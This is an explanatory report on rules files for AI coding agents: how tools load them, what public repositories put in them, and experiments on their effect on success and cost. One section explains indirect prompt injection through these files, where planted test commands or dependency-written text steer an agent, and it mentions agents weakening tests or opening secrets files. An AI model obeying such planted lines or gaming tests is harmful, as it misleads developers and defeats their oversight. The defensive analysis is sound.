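# Rules files for AI coding agents: what they do for reliability and how they can be poisoned

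## What rules files are and how they reach the model

A rules file is a plain-text file of standing instructions for a coding agent, an AI program that edits code and runs commands for a developer. Developers keep the file in the project's folder. The agent loads it in every session and treats it as guidance from the project, such as how to run the tests, which conventions the team follows, and which files to leave alone. The best-known names are AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, Cursor rules and Copilot instructions, and some researchers call them "context files" or "memory files". Teams write rules files to make agents more reliable, but an agent cannot easily determine who wrote a given line, so anyone who manages to change the file can also instruct the agent.

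### Why a coding agent needs one

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that loads files, offers tools and carries out the model's actions. When the user asks for a change, the harness sends the model some text, and the model replies with a next step, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness performs that step, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) uses "context" to mean the complete input to a single model call. The model does not have access to anything the harness leaves out of the context.

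Nothing carries over by itself. Language models keep no memory between calls, which is the reason Cursor's *Rules* gives for having rules at all, and each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with an empty context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A correction that a developer typed on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless someone, or something, wrote it down. Anthropic therefore advises developers to add a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they catch themselves retyping last session's correction. (Claude Code also writes notes for itself, but it keeps those on the developer's own machine and not in the shared project.)

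*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) points out that an agent can usually identify a project's programming language, naming patterns and test directory without help. It has trouble with facts that the project's files don't reveal or are misleading about. Kearns's best example is Kubo, an open-source project written in Go. Any experienced Go programmer would try to build it with the standard command, `go build`, but this is wrong because the project's own `make build` supplies settings that the program requires. One line in Kubo's AGENTS.md corrects that guess.

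### The main files

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, first used a single `.cursorrules` file in the project's top folder. Cursor's *Rules* help page now lists that file as legacy and directs users to the `.cursor/rules` folder, which holds many smaller files. GitHub's Copilot uses `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, and Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, uses `CLAUDE.md`.

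AGENTS.md is an attempt at a common format for rules files. Galster and colleagues date its adoption in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to May 2025 and its specification to August of that year. GitHub's Copilot coding agent began reading it on 28 August 2025 (*Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). Anthropic added support to Claude Code on 18 September 2026, but only for projects that have no CLAUDE.md. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, now hosts the format. An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown, with no required sections or schema.

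Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, scanned 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories and found at least one rules file in 466 of them, about 5%. They looked for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md (the file for Google's agent) and Copilot instructions, but not Cursor's formats. Galster and colleagues later searched 32,564 repositories for any configuration of five agent tools and found it in 2,853, just under 9%. Configuration for Claude Code was the most common, appearing in 1,297 repositories, followed by Copilot in 957 and Cursor in 327. In 493 repositories, there was an AGENTS.md and nothing specific to one tool.

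The two percentages can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the studies used different samples and different lists of qualifying files. Both covered only established public projects that existed before 2024, so they provide little evidence about new projects or private company code. They do support the view that projects that configure an agent normally do so with rules files. In the larger study, most repositories had a single such file and little other agent configuration.

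### From the disk to the context

Which rules files get read depends on the harness, not the model. Microsoft's *Use custom instructions in VS Code* warns that when a developer picks a Claude model in a Copilot session, Copilot's rules for finding files still apply, not Claude Code's.

Agents differ in where they look for rules files. Claude Code starts in the folder where the developer launched it and moves up through the parent folders, collecting every CLAUDE.md. It also reads a personal file from the user's home folder and, in companies that use one, a centrally managed file. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads a personal file first, then moves down from the project's top folder to the working folder, taking at most one file from each folder. Copilot's command-line tool looks in the top folder, the working folder, the folders in between and those along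 the path of any file it is working on. It accepts AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md as well as Copilot's own format. Cursor reads CLAUDE.md too. As a result, several agents often read a file that a team wrote for one.

A rules file can also import other files. In Claude Code, an @ sign followed by a path imports the file at that path, and imported files can import others, up to four steps deep. Someone who reviews only CLAUDE.md may therefore miss some of the text the model receives.

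When a rule loads depends on the tool and its settings. Cursor can apply a rule to every chat, only when a file matching a pattern is in use (such as any file in one folder), or only when the user mentions the rule by name. In a fourth setting, the agent gets a one-line description and loads the full rule if it seems relevant, so loading depends partly on the model's output. Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in and above the working folder at launch, but loads one in a subfolder only when the agent accesses another file there.

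Codex stops adding rules files when their total size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. Claude Code loads each launch-time file in full, up to 4 MiB, but Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because the model follows longer files less closely. Cursor recommends staying under 500 lines.

Cursor puts applicable rules at the start of the context. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, the block of instructions the harness puts at the start of every session. The model therefore receives the file's text in the same role as the user's own requests. Claude Code first removes block-level HTML comments, so maintainers can use them to leave notes for each other. GitHub does not show the user the rules text it adds to the context.

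When a long session fills the context, Claude Code summarizes the conversation and then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. Instructions in that file therefore return word for word, even though the summary may omit instructions the user gave only in chat.

**Settling conflicts.** Here the vendors disagree, sometimes with themselves.

| Tool | Documented by | How it combines files | What wins a conflict |
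|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Joins them all, broadest first, nearest the working folder last | Nothing fixed; the model may follow either |
| Codex | OpenAI | Joins them from the top folder down | The later text, from the folder nearest the work |
| Cursor | Cursor | Merges team, project and user rules | Team over project over user |
| Copilot CLI | GitHub | Combines them and drops duplicates | No general order |

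Codex gives priority to later text and Cursor to earlier sources. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation still gave project rules priority over a user's personal rules. Anthropic had withdrawn that rule by November, and the current text warns that the model may follow either set. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* gives a five-level priority order, but Microsoft's VS Code guide tells readers not to rely on any universal order. According to Kearns, the official AGENTS.md convention gives priority to the nearest file, but explicit user instructions override all the files.

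The confusion is less surprising given that, in most of these cases, both instructions are in the context and the model has to choose between them. A rule about which file "wins" therefore describes what the vendor hopes or expects the model to do. One exception is Codex's handling of a folder that contains a file named AGENTS.override.md. Codex leaves out that folder's ordinary AGENTS.md, so its text never reaches the model.

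### A worked example

Suppose a small team runs a service that charges customers' cards through an outside processor. Its AGENTS.md might look like this:

```
# Payments service
Charges cards and issues refunds through an outside processor.

- Run the tests with `make check`. Plain `pytest` does not start
  the fake processor, so the refund tests fail.
- Store amounts as whole cents, never as decimals.
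- If the processor times out, raise `ChargeUnknown`. Do not retry:
  the first charge may have gone through.
- Never open or change `config/live-keys.env`.
```

Now a developer asks the agent to add partial refunds. Without the file, the agent would have to guess how to run the tests. Because the code is in Python, it would probably try `pytest`, the standard tool. The refund tests would fail for a reason unrelated to the new code, and the agent might spend an hour trying to fix code that wasn't broken.

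The timeout rule guards against a worse mistake: in this service, retrying after a timeout can charge a customer twice. Retrying is usually good practice in network programming, so an agent with no other information could well add it. The agent might learn from the existing code how the team handles timeouts, but not necessarily why, or whether an older function that does retry is a model to copy or a bug.

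Unlike the other lines, the last one is meant to keep the agent away from a file that holds the keys to the live payment system. The team presumably wants the agent to follow it every time.

### Guidance and enforcement

The model reads a rules file and tries to follow it, but strict compliance is not guaranteed. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration." The harness, by contrast, enforces settings itself, whatever the model does. Anthropic therefore tells companies to put coding style, data-handling reminders and other behavioral guidance in a managed CLAUDE.md, and to put blocked commands, blocked file paths and sandboxing in managed settings.

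An enforced control is a permission rule, sandbox or filter that blocks an action regardless of the model's output. The payments team can use a permission rule to deny access to `config/live-keys.env`, so that the harness refuses any request from the model to open the file. If the team relies only on the sentence in AGENTS.md, an agent that overlooks it or concludes that the task requires the keys can still open the file. A team that needs a step to happen every time, such as a check before each commit, can write a hook, a small script that the harness runs at a fixed point.

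Enforced controls also have gaps. A permission rule works only on actions that the harness recognises, and some shell commands are too complex for Claude Code's checker to analyse. For a time in September 2026, Anthropic had the tool apply its file-access denials to these commands as well. This blocked harmless build commands, so Anthropic went back to having the tool ask the user.

Cursor lets administrators mark a team rule as "enforced", but this only stops team members from switching it off. The rule is still text that the model interprets, and Cursor warns that AI guidance should not be a company's only security control.

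The harness's prompts to the user also affect how easily a line of text can lead to a command running on the developer's machine. A trust prompt appears when a tool opens a folder, before the tool loads or runs the folder's contents. Claude Code, for instance, does not run a project's hooks until the user has accepted the trust prompt for that folder. The user accepts or rejects the whole folder, and can do so without reading the rules file inside. Claude Code asks for separate approval the first time a project's file imports something from outside the working folder. Anthropic attributes this precaution to the risk from files that other people commit to a shared project.

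An auto-approve mode lets the agent run commands without asking the user each time. Products differ in what replaces the user's approval. Claude Code's auto mode uses background safety checks instead of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). It became the default permission mode that summer, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag is more permissive, but Claude Code still asks before some dangerous deletions. Under either setting, a person is less likely to see a command before it runs.

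### A special case of prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent may read, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in someone else's code. When the agent opens that material during an ordinary task, the harness adds it to the context, and the model may follow the instructions as though the user had typed them.

The natural remedy is to have the model follow its user and treat everything else as information. Harnesses can help by labelling text by its source. On the day Claude Code gained AGENTS.md support, Anthropic also changed how the tool presents reports from subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent delegates work. Claude Code now indents each report under a header that marks it as subagent output, so that text inside it can't be mistaken for the session's own instructions.

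That remedy does not work for rules files. The current user usually did not write the rules file the agent reads, but the agent is supposed to obey it. A model that ignored every instruction it found in a file would also ignore `make check`, and the team would have to go back to repeating itself in chat. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents treat these files as trusted context by design, which attackers can exploit once a malicious dependency (outside code that the project relies on) can write to them. A label of the kind Anthropic gives to subagent reports would not help, because the correct label for the contents of AGENTS.md is "project instructions", whoever put them there.

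So the model would have to tell a planted line from a genuine one within the same file. Sometimes the content gives it away, as with an order to send the live payment keys to an unfamiliar address, which would look wrong in any file. But if the attacker only replaces `make check` with the name of another script, the line is still a test command where test commands belong. The agent has no independent way of knowing the right command, which is why the team wrote it down. The rule that user instructions come first does not help much either, because a developer who asks for partial refunds has said nothing about how to run the tests, so the request doesn't conflict with the planted line.

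## What developers write in rules files: surveys of public repositories

A planted test command is hard to spot if it looks like the lines around it, so it matters what ordinary rules files contain. Researchers can check this easily because public projects usually keep these files with their code. Several groups have collected them since 2025, and their numbers disagree partly because the groups sampled very different kinds of project.

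### Whose files the researchers read

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 rules files from 1,925 GitHub repositories. The repositories came from a list of those to which coding agents had already contributed, and each had at least five stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The files were CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Copilot instructions. The paper's figures on content come from a sample of 332 files, which two people labelled by hand using 16 categories. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

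Two groups studied rules files for Cursor. Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, examined 401 repositories that use Cursor's newer format, many of them well known. They labelled 30 repositories themselves and had a language model label the others line by line. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 files in the older `.cursorrules` format from 11,427 repositories. Most of these projects are tiny. Half have 29 commits or fewer, and 68.5% have a single maintainer. Sun and colleagues read only 65 files for content, 14 of them in the newer format, and they warn that this sample is not representative.

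*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 83 projects whose authors say they used Cursor or one of four similar editors. The researchers split 325 files into 7,310 separate rules and classified each one. They also surveyed developers and received 99 usable answers from 2,140 delivered invitations.

The newest and broadest survey, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), covered 22,854 active public repositories with at least 1,000 stars. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, well above the 5% and 9% in the earlier scans by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues and by Galster and colleagues. Timing probably explains much of the gap, since only about 1,300 of the 6,006 repositories with either file have a surviving file from before 2026. The `.cursorrules` format has nearly vanished from popular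 projects, with only 94 of these repositories containing such a file.

Language models did most of the labelling in Zarzycki's survey. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on the subject area for at most half, so the survey's topic figures are approximate.

### Tests, builds and coding style

Of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 75.9% contained instructions on testing, 70.8% on implementation details such as coding style, 68.1% on architecture and 63.0% on how to build and run the program. Their debugging category, which includes error handling, appeared in only 25.3% of files.

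Zarzycki sorted the material differently but found a similar mix. Rules about code conventions appeared in 74.4% of repositories with rules files, rules about building and the development environment in 72.6%, and rules about how the agent should work in 67.3%. The most common specific rule, found in about half of the repositories, required the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished. Developers seem to have written some rules in response to problems with agents' behavior. Among files with rules on writing tests, 8.1% forbid trivial tests and 4.9% forbid skipping, weakening or deleting tests.

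The example AGENTS.md for the payments service covers fairly typical subjects, but it is less typical in giving reasons for two of its rules. In Zarzycki's sample, 74.0% of directives come with no reason, and only about one repository in ten cites an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. An attacker who adds a command to such a file therefore doesn't need to make up a reason for it.

Developers don't necessarily write the most rules about what they consider most important. Respondents to Cai and colleagues' survey rated system architecture the most important of 25 categories, but it accounts for only 2.67% of the rules in the 83 projects. Workflow conventions, such as the steps to take before a commit, are the largest category at 9.29%, yet respondents rated them among the least important. This may just be because a workflow takes more lines to write down than an architecture does.

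### How rare security content is

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in 14.8% of files, counting any file that mentioned security, even in one line out of 300. Sun and colleagues labelled passages throughout their 65 Cursor files, and about 4.4% of all the labels concerned security. Because the first figure is a share of files and the second is a share of labels, they don't show that security instructions are three times rarer in Cursor files.

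Jiang and Nam found that security appeared in 34% of repositories but only 2% of lines in the same material. A similar gap would arise if ten files had 25 instructions each and three of those files contained two security rules apiece. Security would then appear in 30% of files but make up only 2.4% of instructions.

| Survey | Share of what | Testing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Files | 75.9% | 14.8% |
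| Zarzycki | Files (estimate) | 67% | 28% |
| Jiang and Nam | Repositories | 68%, with error handling | 34% |
| Jiang and Nam | Lines | 10%, with error handling | 2% |
| Cai and colleagues | Rules | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Labelled passages | 6.0%, with error handling | About 4.4% |

The 4.4% is also rough because it adds 2.5% for security practices to 1.9% for access control, but a table in the same paper lists access control at only 1.0%.

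Zarzycki's 28%, compared with 17% for the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the older sample, could be a sign that developers have begun to write more about security. The 28% is an estimate, with a range of 22% to 33%, after correcting for the model applying too many labels. But Zarzycki's projects are also much more popular, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of popularity from that of time.

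The security content that Sun and colleagues describe is mostly advice about the code the agent will write. Developers tell the agent to validate input, guard database queries against injected commands, or keep sensitive data in secure storage. Some only mention that security matters. These rules guide the model but don't enforce anything, whether or not the team also has an enforced control. Developers also seldom revise them. Cai and colleagues counted 290 security rules but only 21 changes to such rules, 13 of which were deletions.

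Sun and colleagues also looked for "security smells", passages that suggest a risky practice but are not themselves vulnerabilities. These made up about 1.5% of the labelled passages. The paper gives examples of each kind, including contradictions and exposed values, but no separate counts. One file contradicted itself by telling Cursor to name components in camelCase and later telling it to use PascalCase, which capitalizes the first letter too.

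Other files contained a path on the developer's own computer or a link to a private workspace. One gave "banana" as the default secret key for signing login tokens. Anyone who read that file could in principle forge a login to a server still using the default. Sun and colleagues say only that such values may be secrets, and they did not confirm that any was a working credential. The examples therefore show that some developers are careless with these files, but not how often the files leak real keys.

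### How the files grow, and who edits them

Whether developers revise a rules file seems to depend heavily on the project. In the popular repositories Zarzycki studied, 81.8% of the sets of instructions had changed since their creation. Sun and colleagues studied small repositories and found that 67.3% of `.cursorrules` files never changed. About 40% of those files were added within a day of the repository's creation, and Sun and colleagues suspect that many of the repositories are toy projects. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a rate between these two, as 59% to 67% of files had more than one commit, depending on the format.

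Developers who revise their files mostly add to them. The median commit to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words in all three formats that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied. Of the 100 commits they read by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones, and only 19 removed any. Successive edits to AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files typically came about a day apart.

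The reasons for these edits are harder to establish. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 77.8% of developers said they change rules to correct the AI's mistakes. But when the researchers examined 504 changes with a clear motive in the project's history, only 6.4% were made for that reason. Most extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information. The developers may be misremembering, but the method could also produce this gap. The motive is clear when a commit adds a folder and a rule about it, but the repository has no record of a mistake an agent made in a chat window. The survey also counted developers rather than changes, so a developer who corrects one mistake and adds ten rules about new features can truthfully report both motives.

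Of the `.cursorrules` files, 95.8% had only one contributor. The share of repositories with a single maintainer was much lower, so even in team projects, often only one person edits the file, though others may have reviewed it. Repositories in Jiang and Nam's sample averaged 1.7 authors for the whole Cursor rules folder.

Coding agents also edit rules files. Of the 106,279 commits to rules files in Zarzycki's sample, 24.5% carry a marker left by an AI tool. The true share of AI-assisted edits is presumably higher, because not every tool leaves a marker and some projects forbid markers. The person named on a commit may therefore not have written the change.

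Cai and colleagues also tried to measure whether projects comply with a rule after someone adds or changes it. They had a language model judge compliance with 160 rules in up to five commits before each change and up to five after it. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%, but it was already 76% in the commit that made the change. A team that reorganizes its folders and updates the matching rule in one commit would produce that jump even if no agent ever read the file. The study also had no comparison group of similar projects without the rule. Testing whether a rules file improves an agent's work requires having the agent attempt the same tasks with and without it.

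### Copied, generated and inserted text

Of the 99 developers who answered Cai and colleagues' survey, 71 said they have an AI draft the rules, which they then refine, and 38 said they copy and adapt rules from other projects or templates. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Developers can easily copy rules from public collections such as awesome-cursorrules, a GitHub repository of ready-made rules, and the website cursor.directory. Cai and colleagues reproduce a sample from cursor.directory that includes the line "Use functional and declarative programming patterns; avoid classes." Sun and colleagues' example of a typical `.cursorrules` file contains the same line.

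Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of lines in the Cursor repositories they studied were exact duplicates. They traced some to awesome-cursorrules and others to the documentation of software the projects use. Instructions about the model's own behavior were duplicated more often than facts about the project. Excluding complete copies, the average repository had 16.3% duplicated lines, and the ten most extreme had over 96%.

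Zarzycki's figures from October 2026 are far lower than Jiang and Nam's 28.7%. Only 3.4% of the instruction sets share a paragraph with files from at least two other owners, and 1.0% are near-duplicates of another owner's file. However, the measures differ, since two projects can easily share a short line such as "write clear commit messages", while Zarzycki required an identical paragraph of at least 80 characters. Still, Jiang and Nam's figure describes early Cursor users and probably should not be applied to AGENTS.md files today.

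Other text comes from tools. About 16% of Zarzycki's instruction sets contain the signature of an `/init` command, which has the agent inspect the project and draft the file. Some programs also write to a rules file directly. The development server for Next.js, a popular web framework, had inserted a block in 44 repositories warning the model that the framework may differ from what it learned in training. The warning is harmless and possibly useful, but it gives developers an innocent reason to expect text from a dependency in their AGENTS.md, and NVIDIA warned that a malicious dependency could write to the same file.

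### The vendor's own instructions

A rules file is only part of what the model receives. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents in an empty folder and intercepted the first request each sent to its main model. With no developer-written files present, nearly all the text apart from a short test prompt came from the agent itself. The latest Claude Code request captured was 74,078 characters long, most of it descriptions of tools. By comparison, Zarzycki's median instruction set has 818 words, or very roughly 5,000 characters.

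The vendor's text can contradict the project's. All but one of the 493 Claude Code releases captured included an instruction to credit Claude as a co-author in commit messages. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of repositories with rules on commit messages forbid AI attribution. When a developer uses Claude Code in those projects, the model may receive two opposite instructions, only one of which is visible in the repository. Vendors also revise their text often, with changes between 29% of consecutive releases, so an update can change the instructions that accompany a rules file even if the file stays the same.

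### Why nobody has counted the poisoned files

None of these researchers was looking for poisoned files, and their methods would have missed many of them. They sorted instructions by subject, so even a careful reader would have labelled a planted test command "testing". Jiang and Nam removed code blocks, which could contain malicious commands, before their analysis. They also excluded repositories that only offered templates, although a payload in a template might spread to every project that copied it.

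To estimate how many files are malicious, researchers would have to follow each command to the script it runs and find out whether the person who added it had the project's permission. The surveys did neither, so they don't show whether poisoned files are common or rare.

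## Experiments on task success, cost and code security

There are good reasons to expect a rules file to make an agent more reliable. A line such as `make check` gives the agent a command it would otherwise have to guess, and a written correction carries over to the next session. Some rules, such as the payments team's timeout rule, also specify what the agent should do when something fails.

These arguments are about single well-chosen lines, but a whole file also takes up context, may be out of date and may ask for work the task doesn't need. It can even make an agent perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent's score on hidden tests, which agents cannot see while they work, fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it had a rules file.

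### The ETH Zurich study

The most thorough test of whether rules files help agents solve tasks is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich. The researchers started with SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents, which gives an agent real problem reports from popular Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix, then runs tests on the result. None of the projects in its 300-task Lite version has a developer-written rules file, so the researchers built a second benchmark, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories that have one.

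The researchers began with 5,694 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Codex, running GPT-5.2, did much of the sorting, set up the software, and wrote a standard description of each task. It also wrote new tests, because most pull requests came without any. These tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. The researchers inspected every task and loosened the tests for 25 of them, for instance where a test required one particular error message.

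Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once per condition. In one condition there was no rules file. In another, the agent worked with a file generated by its vendor's recommended command, such as `/init`. In the third, which was possible only for the 138 new tasks, it had the file that the project's developers had written. A task counted as solved only if every test passed. The results on the new tasks were:

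| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points on average, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about one time in five. Overall, the agents solved 13 more tasks in 552 attempts. Qwen, the weakest model, solved 11 more, and Claude Code solved four fewer.

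Generated files lowered the success rate by about 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant. The success rate was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a significant difference (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives this gap as 7%, which is the relative difference.

The first version of the paper reported a gain of about 4% for developer-written files, a figure the researchers have since revised. Neither version shows that rules files have no effect. The standard error on each success rate for the new tasks is about four percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real improvement of two or three.

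The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by an average of about 19% across the four agents. For Claude Code, the cost rose from $1.15 to $1.30 per task. Agents also took more steps in every case, and these increases were statistically significant.

### Following the file without solving more tasks

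The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and almost never otherwise. With a rules file, agents also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. GPT-5.2 generated 20% more reasoning text with a developer-written file than with none.

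An agent can follow every rule in its rules file and still write incorrect code. Suppose the payments agent runs `make check`, as told, and all the existing tests pass. Its new code might still allow two partial refunds that add up to more than the original charge. The existing tests don't cover this because partial refunds are new, but a hidden test would catch the error, so the agent would fail the task.

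*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports failures of this kind in a smaller experiment from July 2026, which used 17 tasks from three Python repositories. It compared three conditions: no rules file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could look up. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17, three times in each condition, for 288 usable runs. Claude Code's pass rate rose from 53.3% without a file to 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%.

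Khatri detected no effect on correctness, but the experiment could have missed a large one. Khatri estimated by simulation that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri read cases where the agent's code failed only one to four tests. In one, the task was to refresh a login token ahead of time, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule from the existing code but wired up the check incorrectly. Khatri judged that no fact in an AGENTS.md would have fixed these mistakes. Reruns of two such tasks with the real AGENTS.md files never turned a failing task into a passing one.

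Rules files also repeat a lot of what an agent can find elsewhere. Eight of the 12 developer-written files in the ETH Zurich study contained an overview of the codebase, and most generated files did too. Yet agents with a rules file needed about as many steps as agents without one to reach the first file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps, partly because it kept searching for and rereading the rules file even though it was already in its context.

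To test this explanation, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation and reran every agent except Claude Code, which they excluded because of cost. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This supports Kearns's advice to write down what the project's files don't reveal, and suggests that a generated file could be worthwhile in a project with little documentation.

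The design of the benchmark may also hide some of the benefit. Codex wrote the task descriptions after seeing the real fix, with instructions to specify the task precisely without leaking the solution. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success without a rules file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. A clearer request made far more difference than any rules file. In ordinary use, a developer may type one vague sentence and rely on the rules file for the rest, but this study doesn't show how well that works.

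The tests also barely measure whether an agent follows a team's conventions. The researchers wanted tests that would accept any working solution, so an agent could ignore the project's naming rules and still pass, even though the team might reject the same code in review. Gloaguen and colleagues found no general improvement in success, but they conclude that rules files are useful for specifying unusual practices.

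### Why the cost findings differ

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents finish sooner with a rules file, which seems to contradict the ETH Zurich result. In the study, Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, attempted 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.64%). Median output fell by 16.58%, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process and vendors bill for.

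The two studies measured different things. Output is a small share of the tokens an agent uses, because the harness resends the growing context to the model at every step. In the Lulla study, the median run without a rules file used 116,609 input tokens and 2,925 output tokens. With the file, median output fell by 485 tokens but median input rose by about 4,000, and the median total was 1.3% higher. Vendors charge more per token for output and less for repeated input, so the cost could have risen or fallen, but Lulla and colleagues didn't calculate it.

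The mean total fell by 9.9%, though not significantly, while the median barely changed. A few runs with very high totals probably dropped sharply, while the typical run stayed about the same.

The study also didn't test whether the code was correct. The researchers looked at 50 of the tasks to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but the time savings could still include runs where the agent stopped early with a wrong answer.

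Two of the four combinations in the ETH Zurich study ran Codex, so Khatri misdescribes it in suggesting that the two studies disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude models. One of the Codex combinations used GPT-5.2, which, judging by its name, is probably closely related to the model in Lulla and colleagues' experiment. With the developers' files, that combination's average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54, although the estimate is noisy.

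Task size may better explain why the studies' results differ. Lulla and colleagues accepted only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, while the average fix in CTXBench changed 119 lines and the largest nearly 2,000. Lulla and colleagues speculate that a rules file saves the agent from exploring the project, which could take up much of the time spent on a small fix. However, Gloaguen and colleagues measured how quickly agents reached the relevant files and found that rules files did not get them there faster.

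The instructions themselves probably matter most. When the ETH Zurich researchers removed the testing section from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Agents follow instructions to test more, and the extra testing adds to the cost. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in prompts, where requests for deeper analysis, alternative solutions or unusually strong certainty can add work without a matching gain in success.

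A warning about slow tests can save time. The AGENTS.md in one of Khatri's repositories includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it, and average running time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. Codex showed no such saving. Still, the warning is a plausible explanation for Claude Code's saving, so some rules files may raise costs while others save time.

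### Useful, random and prohibitive rules

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether good rules work better than irrelevant ones, as they should if the content of a rules file matters. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and first ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, three times without rules. They kept 58 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice, since rules can't show much effect on a task that it always or never solves.

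The agent solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules. It solved 63.8% with a set of best practices that the researchers had selected, and the same share with three rules files drawn at random from public collections. It solved 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming and 56.9% with a popular set of rules whose sentences had been shuffled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having rules at all, perhaps because any relevant-sounding instructions make the model work more carefully.

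Their evidence for this is weak. None of the seven rule sets differed significantly from the baseline on its own. The researchers rely on all seven scoring higher, which would be as unlikely as seven heads in a row if the comparisons were independent. But all seven use the same baseline, a single attempt at each task, so if those attempts happened to go badly, every rule set would look good.

That may well be what happened. In the next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same 58 tasks without rules, averaged over three attempts. Only two of the seven rule sets scored higher, and four scored lower. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% with the 18 selected rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% with none. These results don't show that rules, including random ones, improve success.

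The researchers removed the 18 rules one at a time and counted a rule as helpful if success fell by more than five points without it. The three helpful rules were all prohibitions, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. The four harmful rules were all positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. Removing the rule against refactoring (reorganizing) code unrelated to the task had the largest effect, lowering success by 20 points (p = 0.016). But with 18 rules tested, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

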